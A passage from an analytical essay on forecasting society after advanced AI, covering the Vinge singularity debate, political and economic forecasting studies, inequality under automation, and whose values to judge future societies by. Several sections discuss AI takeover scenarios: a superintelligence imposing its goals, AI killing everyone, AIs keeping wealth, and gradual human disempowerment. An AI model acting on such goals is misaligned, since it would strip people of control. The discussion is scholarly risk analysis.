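In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected objections to Vinge in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. A two-week open discussion followed on an email list for Extropians, enthusiasts for radical technology.

Bostrom, one of the thirteen, complained that people used "the singularity" for three separate claims: that change will become extremely fast, that there will be superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. The third claim could be false even if the other two were true, since very fast change can still follow a predictable course.

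He also thought the unpredictability claim was much stronger than people realised. It means that we can know nothing about the later world, rather than only a little. If that were so, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because we couldn't anticipate how anything we do now would affect the world after it.

This objection shows that nobody can consistently accept the claim and also give advice about the long run. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since a discouraging claim can still be true. In 1993 Vinge both accepted the claim and gave such advice. He wrote that people have the freedom to set the initial conditions and so make things go less badly, though he admitted that the right nudge may not be obvious. The objection also applies to pessimists, because people who think the later world is completely unknowable can't oppose it on the grounds that it will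 probably be bad.

Bostrom gave several examples of what could still be predicted. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere expanding at a large fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, economic theory should explain some of their behaviour. He also argued that the makers of a superintelligence would give it its values, and that it would then be powerful enough to make the world fit them. To predict the later world, we might only have to work out what those people will value. Each plausible set of values would set a different course for history, which history would then follow to the end.

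These examples all depend on assumptions about goals. Space colonisation is likely if the superintelligence has a goal that more matter and energy would help it achieve, but not if its goal is small and local. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if someone made a serious mistake. That restriction now looks like the weakest part of his case, because Soares and others think developers don't know how to avoid the mistake. Without assumptions about goals, we can predict only that an AI will achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it is capable enough.

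In 1998 Yudkowsky, another of the thirteen, answered "Yes" when asked whether the singularity would be a good thing. He reasoned that superintelligent beings would be better than us at working out what is ultimately good, and more likely to act on it. Bostrom called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being will turn to some worthy goal, and imagined a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. Yudkowsky now wants superintelligence banned. Both of his verdicts assume that it would be enormously capable, so they differ in the goals he expects it to have.

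The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman minds would take over every decision. He noted that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species because their interests mostly differ. He also argued that physics limits what any mind can do. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. We can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Vinge granted that Nielsen had found clear goals that even a superintelligence couldn't reach. He also agreed that humans and superhumans might live side by side, perhaps because the superhumans preferred to live on the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that second-rate superhumans might stay behind.

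### Goldfish and ants

Vinge compared our chance of understanding superhuman minds to a goldfish's chance of understanding us. Hanson replied that a creature isn't necessarily baffled by every mind more intelligent than its own. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a good deal about minds in general. He added that many people working together can understand things that none of them could alone. He thought the future would be harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has been, with no point beyond which prediction is impossible.

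Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt intuitively that superhumans would be unknowable, but found Hanson's more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's and draw on something like extraordinarily good intuition. He was confident, however, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". He thought their real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people accept that a billion years of progress could produce a world we can hardly imagine, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

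Hal Finney made a similar comparison, with insects, in a post to the Extropians email list (1998). Insects don't understand people, but they probably don't understand anything, so Finney asked instead whether the model of the world built into their instincts works when they meet us. It often does. Butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is sensible because some people catch them. Ants, lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that even if we are like ants to a superintelligence, we may be able to predict the parts of its behaviour that our own models can represent.

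Finney is right that a crude model can be accurate about the things it covers, but it can leave out what matters most. A butterfly can flee from a person walking through its meadow, but it cannot represent the decision to build a car park there, which matters far more to it. People could similarly be good at predicting their everyday dealings with a superintelligence and still miss the decision that determines what happens to them. Unlike butterflies, we can at least ask whether there are such decisions.

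Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is really a horizon, which nobody ever reaches because it moves ahead as people become more intelligent and see further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way. But he preferred his own term, because a large enough change makes it doubtful that someone is still the same person afterwards. A child has grown out of an embryo, he wrote, yet it seems wrong to say that the embryo moved towards its horizon. Lorrey's point is therefore most useful to people who expect to change along with the technology, and doesn't help someone who has to decide now whether to begin.

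### What remains of the thesis

Vinge ended up defending only the milder claim, and only that claim holds up. Exact actions and the content of new discoveries are unpredictable in principle, and superhuman AI would make them a larger part of history. Broad outcomes can still be predictable when we know what the most capable agents want, or when physical limits rule out the alternatives. But Bostrom conceded in 1998 that even a person who knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible might be unable to imagine what those pleasures would feel like.

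How much unpredictability matters depends on the verdict. A broad prediction supports a verdict when all the possibilities it covers are about equally good or bad. "Everyone will be dead" covers countless arrangements of matter, but we hardly care about the differences between them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to show only that most of the goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone. They don't need to know what it would build afterward.

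"The AI will achieve its makers' goals" is a different sort of prediction. Suppose a forecaster is certain of it, but half of the equally likely futures it covers are worth +100 and half are worth −100. Their expected value is zero, so her certainty gives her no reason to welcome or oppose the change. She needs to know more about the goals, though not about the inventions that will serve them. Someone who hopes for good lives after superintelligence is like the airport passenger, who needn't know the route but does need to know where the driver wants to go. But the passenger knows what an airport is like, while a person who trusts an AI to bring about a good future may not know in any detail what that future contains, including effects that nobody has thought of.

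## What can be forecast about politics and economics after advanced AI

Popper and Vinge did not rule out broad predictions about society, but people may still be bad at making them. Testing this requires collecting forecasts and later comparing them with what happened. Most old predictions are no use for this. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has looked into long-range forecasting, points out that many are too vague to judge and that others concern things nobody measures reliably any more.

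### Bombs and borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about world politics that nobody could fully score until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second, a mix of specialists and well-educated generalists. They estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance, unlike questions such as who will be president in 25 years.

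The researchers used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
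|---|---|---|
| Questions where a change occurred within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average score of generalists | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists scored about 0.05, where lower is better, while someone who predicted no change anywhere would have scored 0.12. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the generalists. But specialists in border disputes did no better than anyone else, and errors about borders grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. If that continued, border forecasts looking a little more than 50 years ahead would be no better than always saying 50 per cent.

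Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that the science is better for nuclear proliferation than for the breakup of states, since engineers know what it takes to build a bomb far better than anyone knows what makes a country break up. One forecaster in 1997 reasoned about causes rather than extending a trend, writing that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and that sanctions would be no match for nationalist passions in South Asia and North Korea. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons within ten years.

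This is a small study, and its participants spent about a minute on each country. Nearly two thirds of their answers were zero. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, calculates that even on the hardest nuclear task, the 25-year forecasts, specialists would rank a country that acquired nuclear weapons above one that didn't 97 per cent of the time. It suggests that the forecasters were probably unusually good and the questions fairly easy.

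One question in the 1997 round had almost no precedent, which makes it more like a question about transformative AI. Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 11 per cent within 25 years and the others at 18 per cent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse. We can't tell whether they understood the risk or the world was lucky, because we saw only one outcome. Both groups put the risk over 100 years at about 40 per cent, so knowing which group had been more accurate wouldn't have helped anyone choose between their long-range forecasts.

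The study shows that specialists could foresee some political changes 25 years ahead, in a period when states, armies and treaties worked much as before. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change jumps. They add that the best forecasters may be the most vulnerable to such a jump, because they project a steady risk forward most carefully. Transformative AI would by definition be such a jump.

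### How forecasts about AI have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or disease, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the organisers encouraged participants to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about the long run, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's views.

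By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. A single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four results, so they are not independent failures. The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which still cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024 when the experts had expected $3.50, so the AI results do not show that technology in general advances faster than expected.

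Two other results bear more directly on predictions of the far future. Individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that extended current trends or even predicted no change. Accuracy on the short-run questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about extinction or other long-run risks. Tetlock's nuclear specialists could point to their better five-year forecasts as a reason to trust their 25-year ones, but so far nobody on either side of the argument about AI risk can do the same.

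Later forecasts have kept moving in the same direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), another of the institute's surveys, put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 60 per cent. Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, about a year later. This doesn't refute the forecast, but the proof came early in the fifteen years it covered.

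The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the experts surveyed gave AI a 35 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier, though most individuals had changed their minds only a little. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5 per cent of the experts said it would be somewhat or very positive, although 68.4 per cent thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Researchers could check the prediction about relationships in 2046, but they couldn't check the overall judgement in the same way, because it also depends on how much relationships matter compared with everything else.

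AI may become better at forecasting than people. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be chance, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how this success holds up on less ordinary questions. The first kind he lists is conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, and most questions about society after advanced AI are of this kind.

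Compounding growth makes forecasting harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI is growing about tenfold a year, and warn that when growth is exponential, a median forecast may give decision-makers very little information. If someone is unsure whether growth will be threefold or tenfold a year, their estimates of the total after ten years will range from 59,000 to 10 billion times today's, and a figure halfway between would be far from both.

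### What economists expect if progress is fast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of conditional forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, by 2030 AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance.

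The forecasters didn't expect even this scenario to overturn the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives their median forecasts for the United States in 2050 under the scenario. The economy would grow by 3.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.5 per cent when they didn't assume the scenario. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 63 to 55 per cent, with AI accounting for about half of the fall. The richest tenth would own 80 per cent of the wealth, a share last seen in 1939.

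These medians are very uncertain. The economists' 80 per cent range for growth in this scenario ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year. Over 25 years, 1 per cent growth would make the economy about 28 per cent larger, while 7 per cent would make it more than five times as large. Better information about AI might not narrow this range much. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2 per cent of the variance in the forecasts lay between the scenarios, so most of the disagreement was about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

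Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 per cent, because none ever has. Others pointed out that power stations take years to build and that earlier inventions, such as electricity, took decades to raise productivity. Construction times might still limit growth, though robots that work faster than people might also build faster. The argument from precedent is weaker, because rich countries have never grown that fast partly for lack of workers, and the scenario removes that limit. A few respondents, by contrast, doubted that American GDP would still mean anything or that the United States would still exist.

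### Inequality when machines replace workers

The economist Thomas Piketty claims that because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns, inequality tends to keep growing unless something like a war or heavy taxation interrupts it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell, a co-author of the economists' survey, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was probably wrong about the past but will be right about a fully automated future.

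In the past, capital needed workers. A delivery firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh van, because no one is free to drive it. As owners accumulate vans, drivers become scarce and can ask for higher wages, so part of the gain from new capital goes to people who own no capital. If the vans drive themselves, and other machines build and repair them, the eleventh van earns as much as the tenth. Owners can then keep adding vans without sharing the proceeds with drivers, and eventually almost all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

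Differences in saving then compound. Suppose one family has ten times the wealth of another, both earn a 10 per cent annual return and neither earns wages. The richer family saves 80 per cent of its income and the poorer one 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. After 50 years the richer family has about 66 times as much. A family that starts with no wealth never gains any unless someone gives it money. Poor countries have a similar problem, because many of them caught up by offering cheap labour to foreign investors, who would no longer want it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It would have to be global, or the capital would move to wherever the tax was lowest.

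The argument depends most on the assumption that machines can replace nearly all labour. If people insisted on human nurses, judges and musicians, their labour would become the scarce input and their wages could rise a lot. The surveyed economists evidently expect something like this, or expect automation to take longer, since even in their rapid-progress scenario more than half of adults are in the labour force in 2050.

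The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more serious objection soon after the essay appeared. Trammell and Patel assume that people will still own and control the machines long after the machines do all the work and most of the thinking. Ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it, and in this future those would be machines too. The AIs might keep the wealth for themselves, or a government that controlled them might take it. This is a good reason to doubt the essay's picture of the year 2150, but a weaker reason to doubt its picture of the first few decades, when today's property law would probably still apply.

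### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose control of society without any AI trying to seize it. Its argument has five steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in each of these roles, and competition pushes companies and states to use it.
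3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that employ nobody can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that lives on taxes from those companies has little reason to refuse.
5. In the end people can't reverse the process, and may struggle to secure even the things they need to live.

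The argument depends mostly on its first step. Oil states provide some evidence for it, since governments that can live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many allow them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly. Few employers need them, yet rich democracies treat them generously, because they vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. The vote might protect people without jobs in the same way. Kulveit and his co-authors would reply that voting has never had to protect people on its own, in a country where the government could replace its officials, police and soldiers with machines. That situation has no precedent, so the examples of Norway and the pensioners are only mildly reassuring.

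Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the paper that this outcome is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its designers intend. People with loyal, very capable AI advisers would presumably notice they were losing influence and could ask the advisers how to stop it. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power from everyone else.

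His objection works well if people lose power gradually without noticing, but less well if competition drives the loss. Every skipper in a fishing fleet may know that the fish are running out, and each will still go to sea if the others do. Similarly, a loyal adviser might tell a government that replacing its officials with AI will weaken its citizens in the long run, but that refusing will leave it behind its neighbours next year. In that case, good advice helps only if it includes a way for rivals to make and keep agreements.

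*Capital in the 22nd Century* and *Gradual Disempowerment* start from nearly the same cause but describe different outcomes. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a small class of owners controls almost everything, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* even the owners may lose control. Both predict that people who work for a living would lose bargaining power. This prediction is better supported than either full scenario because it needs fewer assumptions.

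Several researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* helped organise a workshop in Vancouver in July 2025, called *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are there any good ones?*, to look for a better outcome. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and an equilibrium is an arrangement that lasts because nobody who could change it has a reason to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spoke there about whether good values can compete. A group that cares only about expanding might outgrow one that spends some of its resources on kindness or beauty. An authority strong enough to prevent this could also become a tyranny. The workshop did not settle whether any good equilibria exist, but this is only weak evidence that none do, since people had hardly begun to look.

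### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Both arguments assume that AI will become capable enough to replace people. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask what justifies confidence in this assumption. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics, and argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how history works. A confident transformationalist has to show that machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technological progress will stay exponential.

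People have overestimated such patterns before. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output was doubling quickly and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have done no better. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who thinks most growth levels off in an S-shaped curve, expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it is now about 92 per cent. These examples count against extending a single curve for decades, whether it predicts acceleration or levelling off.

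Some of the doubts in *Making AI Inevitable* look much weaker now. It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI trained on human behaviour would be unlikely to do better than humans or show them anything new. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample. Whether machines can be intelligent in the relevant sense now matters much less, because their economic effects depend on what they can do. The doubts about how quickly capable machines will change society still stand, and the economists' survey found the widest disagreement on this question.

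Fisher and Severini also argue that belief in AGI's inevitability reinforces itself. If companies and governments are sure that someone will build AGI, each has a reason to build it first. If AGI then becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

A small example shows how this can work. Suppose two companies would both prefer that nobody built a dangerous system. Each values a world where neither builds it at 10, building it alone at 6, a race between them at 3, and letting its rival build it alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will build with probability p, its expected values are:

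Build: 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p

Hold back: 0p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p

Building is the better choice for a company if it thinks the chance that the other will build is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If each company is 90 per cent sure that the other will build, both build. If each puts the chance at 20 per cent, neither does. Both forecasts come true, though the technology and the companies' wishes are the same in each case.

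A forecast that companies will race to build advanced AI can help cause that race only by influencing people who would rather not race. A company that wants to build the system whatever its rivals do won't change its plans because of a forecast, and believing that a system will be built doesn't make it technically possible. But many people in the industry describe themselves as reluctant racers. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is predicting what other people will do, and they may take his prediction into account when they decide.

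Publishing a forecast can also prevent the predicted outcome. Kulveit and his co-authors presumably hope that theirs will do so, by persuading people to keep institutions dependent on humans. If it does, a researcher who later scores it by Tetlock's method would mark it wrong, even though it might have accurately described what would have happened without the warning.

### Which claims have the most support

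The safest claims about an economy after advanced AI are about its constraints. If nobody pays wages, people can live only on what they own, what they make for themselves or what others give them. However rich everyone becomes, they can't all own the same house by the sea. These claims hold for any kind of AI and can be trusted without a record of successful forecasts, but they leave most questions open.

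Claims about tendencies have less support. The claim that people lose bargaining power when nobody needs their work includes a cause and has partial precedents, and two otherwise conflicting arguments both depend on it. But laws, habits and deliberate effort can counteract a tendency, as happened in Norway. The size and timing of a tendency's effects are also much harder to predict than their direction. The economists were fairly sure that rapid progress would reduce the share of adults in work, but their range for 2050 was 45.5 to 61 per cent.

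Predictions about particular institutions have the least support. Forecasters can hardly say which borders will move in the next 50 years, even in a world of familiar states, so nobody can be confident about whether there will be a global tax on capital in 2100 or who will be able to vote. Yet these details often determine whether a society in which machines do all the paid work would be a good place to live.

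## Whose values to judge by when values themselves will change

Even a complete forecast of a future society wouldn't show whether it was good, because the people living there may approve of things we would deplore. In one imaginary country in 2150, AI systems run the courts, the budget and the police, and listen to every conversation. Elections ended decades ago, after turnout fell to almost nothing. The people are healthy, safe and cheerful. Nearly all of them say they wouldn't want elections or privacy back, and many find it faintly disgusting to want to hide anything.

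Someone judging this country could use our present values, its own people's values or a compromise between the two. They could also ask what people would value after much more thought, or what is valuable regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Judging by present values

Even now, "our values" are not a single standard. Many people would condemn the country because they think people should govern themselves, even if someone else could do it better. Others value elections only as protection against bad rulers, and may have no complaint if the machines rule well.

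A bigger problem is that people in the past, judging by their own values, would have rejected changes we now prize. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), notes that most societies once regarded slaves and women as morally inferior. Hopster, in *Future value change* (2022), gives the smaller example of birth outside marriage, which was a serious moral matter in England until the early twentieth century and now hardly matters there.

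This argument is weaker than it seems, because we call these changes improvements by the standards of the values they produced. People in the contented country can likewise say that humanity slowly outgrew secrecy and politics. Each generation can therefore see the changes that led to its own values as progress, even if values have got worse.

Some old values rested on mistakes of fact, such as false beliefs about what women could do. We should trust our own values less where they rest on similar assumptions. If we value privacy only because we expect people to misuse what they learn about us, we might have no reason to miss it in a country where nobody misuses such information.

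### Judging by their values

The country is a success by its own people's values. Judging by those values avoids telling contented people that they are wrong about their own lives, but it also means counting any change as good if the change itself makes people approve of it.

People's values often adapt to their surroundings without anyone planning it. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018), a book about decisions that change what the decider cares about, cites evidence that training as a police officer changes people's values to suit the job. Emigrants' values also move towards those of their new country, according to research Pettigrew describes in a 2021 piece of the same title for Open for Debate.

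AI could let people change values deliberately. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* predicts that most of the beings we create will be AIs whose preferences we can choose, and that people will probably be able to choose their own future preferences too. A government could use this technology to make itself universally popular without governing any better.

To show the problem, Pettigrew imagines a woman in an oppressive society who can either campaign against the oppression, which would help a little, or train herself to like it. The numbers here are illustrative values that her past, present and future selves place on the resulting world.

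| Choice | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to like the oppression | 20 | 20 | 90 | 43 |
| Reduce the oppression | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If she counts all her selves equally, she should learn to like the oppression, and she has even more reason to if she counts only her future self. Pettigrew finds such conclusions unpalatable in many cases and monstrous in others.

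The contented people's refusal to go back is also weaker evidence than it seems. Pettigrew describes a woman who can conceive now, while she carries a virus that would very probably give her child an aggressive cancer at around forty, or wait three months until the virus has gone. She will love her child equally whichever she chooses, and wouldn't exchange it for any other. He argues that she should compare how much she would value her life after each choice, not whether she would later prefer the child she has to the one she might have had. Since she would be equally glad either way, her present preference for a healthy child decides the matter. Similarly, citizens of a democratic country in 2150 might be just as unwilling to swap places with the contented people, and then neither refusal would show which future is better.

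Some kinds of approval still deserve more weight than others. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the planet unless humans agree on one form of ethical life. After a couple of generations, people might well agree. To keep them agreeing, the Martians would have to maintain the terror, destroy people's ability to reflect or supply a myth that justified the arrangement. Williams concedes that if people could live stably and reflectively without any of these, the Martians must have given them a satisfactory way of life.

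This suggests a test for the contented country. Its people could learn exactly how the elections ended and who shaped their tastes, hear the best case for reversing both, and see whether they still approved. The test would expose approval that depends on fear or ignorance, but it wouldn't help if someone had designed the people to approve however much they reflected.

### Giving weight to both

Pettigrew's own answer is a compromise. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self values each outcome by taking a weighted average of the values that all the selves would give it. It then uses its own credences to calculate the expected value of each choice.

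He suggests in Open for Debate that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future. Suppose we value the contented country at −60, compared with a democratic alternative at 0, and its people value it at +80. If w is the weight on their values, the combined value is

80w − 60(1 − w) = 140w − 60

The result is positive if w, the weight on the values of the country's people, is above 3/7, or about 0.43. The country scores +10 with equal weights, so we should welcome it, but −25 if w is 0.25, in which case we should oppose it.

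The calculation assumes that both groups' numbers are on the same scale, and that we can know how people with different values would rate their lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that anyone can know this before going through the change. The analogy between a person and a society is also imperfect, because a generation that neglects its successors' wishes harms other people, not just itself as a woman would by neglecting her future self's.

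The judgment then depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves that share more of our memories, beliefs and values, which makes it harder to justify a change by manufacturing approval of it. He would also give weight to past selves whose sacrifices we benefit from. For a society, this might mean counting the people who went to prison for the right to vote, who would presumably have hated the contented country.

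If we give less weight to distant values, we discount better values as well as worse ones. Susanne Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that he will be more selfish when he retires. Pettigrew's weights favour the charity. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now but will be generous later, and the same weights favour keeping the money. A slave-owning society that used these weights would likewise discount the views of descendants who had abolished slavery.

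Burri points out that Pettigrew's theory allows a further rule that gives morally better values more weight. That rule would fix Fernanda's case. But anyone using it has to know which values are better, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the compromise.

### Values after more thought

Perhaps the right standard is what people would value if they knew more and thought for longer. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for a "long reflection", in which a world safe from catastrophe might spend many centuries debating the good life before doing anything irreversible. This standard could correct both sides. The contented people might decide they had given up elections out of laziness, and we might decide that our love of privacy was mostly fear of our neighbours.

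The main trouble is that people who start from different values, or hear the same arguments in a different order, could disagree permanently even after reflection. The conditions of the debate matter too. People who can talk in private may be more willing to defend unpopular views, including the view that privacy matters. If the contented people debate with the systems listening, they may reach a different result than they would in private, and we can't say which debate was the proper one without already taking a view on privacy.

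Williams adds that reflection itself takes up part of a life. A society devoted to what John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living" is only one kind of society, and it rules out some ways of life, possibly including those most worth living. Williams still thinks free inquiry is good and should be encouraged, but he doesn't treat it as a neutral way to find the best life.

Another option is to defer to wiser successors, whether AIs or people with greatly enlarged minds. We might expect them to answer our questions, such as whether privacy is valuable in itself, and also to give up some of our concepts and think in ones we lack. A physician in 1300 who deferred to the medicine of 2000 might have hoped to learn which of the four bodily humours to drain for each disease. Modern doctors have no answer to his question because they have dropped the theory behind it. Our successors may likewise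 decide that "privacy" was our name for several different things, and ask different questions.

Neither kind of deference provides a verdict now, since we don't know what our successors will conclude. We would also have to tell whether they were wiser than us or just different. An AI's record of correct factual answers is a good reason to trust its next factual answer but a weaker reason to trust its aims, as Bostrom's imaginary maker of park benches shows. When AIs use concepts we lack, we can hardly check their conclusions, though we may be able to check whether they reached them through open inquiry. We would need that check even if the contented people were much cleverer than we are, because someone could still have arranged their contentment.

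### Values that don't depend on anyone's attitudes

Some philosophers think that certain things are good whatever anyone feels about them. If self-government is one of these things, a country without it lacks something important even if everyone there is content. This view explains how everyone could be mistaken about what is good, even in a whole civilisation of careful thinkers.

It is much less useful for reaching a verdict, because people who believe in such values disagree about what they are. In practice they have to rely on their own convictions or on further argument, so they again face the difficulties of judging by present values and by reflection. Williams also doubts that agreement in ethics could be evidence in the way that agreement in science is. Scientists who agree without coercion may do so because they have found the truth about the world. Williams thinks that if people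 freely came to agree on a way of life, their basic desires and interests would explain it. That agreement would still matter a great deal, but beings with different desires would have no reason to join it.

### Mapping the values people might come to hold

To judge by later people's values, or even to give those values some weight, we need an idea of what they could be. Danaher calls the study of possible future values axiological futurism, after axiology, the theory of what is good and bad. He complains that people who worry about the future often predict great changes in technology but hardly any in values, and so may overlook valuable futures.

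Danaher describes an axiology as a set of views about what is good and bad and whose interests count. It also includes a ranking of these goods and beings, and the attitude to take to them, such as maximising a good or protecting it. His "axiological possibility space" contains every combination of these, which makes it enormous. The ten goods he gives as examples, from pleasure to food, can be ranked in more than 3.6 million orders, and that number doesn't include the different possible views about whose interests count.

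A society moves through this space when it adds or drops a value, gives moral weight to more or fewer beings, or changes its priorities. The contented country has dropped privacy and put comfort above self-government. Danaher thinks both ideas and material conditions drive such changes, usually by influencing each other.

The first step in exploring the space is to identify the different forms a value can take. Equality, for example, can be equality of opportunity or of outcome, and a society can score high or low on each, which gives four possibilities. Researchers then use history, cross-cultural comparisons and psychological experiments to work out what moves societies from one position to another. Danaher also wants groups from several disciplines to generate ideas separately, criticise them together and agree on a common result, because authors working alone tend to focus on one technology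 and follow their own prejudices.

His example of the method builds on the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values. Foragers can't store much and have to share, so they tend to be egalitarian, while farming societies came to justify hierarchy. Danaher thinks the kind of intelligence a society relies on will matter more in the coming decades. He draws a triangle with an ideal type at each corner:

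- **Individual intelligence** goes with self-reliance, responsibility and freedom from interference.
- **Collective intelligence** goes with solidarity, cohesion and common ownership.
- **Artificial intelligence** goes with leisure, play and abundance, in a society where machines do the important thinking and people mainly receive the benefits.

Real societies lie somewhere inside the triangle, and the contented country is close to the artificial corner. Seen this way, giving up self-government might be part of a wider change in values, in which people come to care less about being responsible for anything. Danaher admits that the model is too simple. He offers it for planning rather than prediction, and says that someone still has to work out which positions in the triangle are worth defending.

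Hopster accepts the project but wants a stricter test of which possibilities to take seriously. Danaher had dismissed as implausible a world where the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Hopster points out that nothing we know strictly excludes that world, so he argues that a realistic possibility also needs some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism that could bring it about or a historical precedent. The contented country passes this test because large populations have lived without elections, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a mechanism by which machines could take over government.

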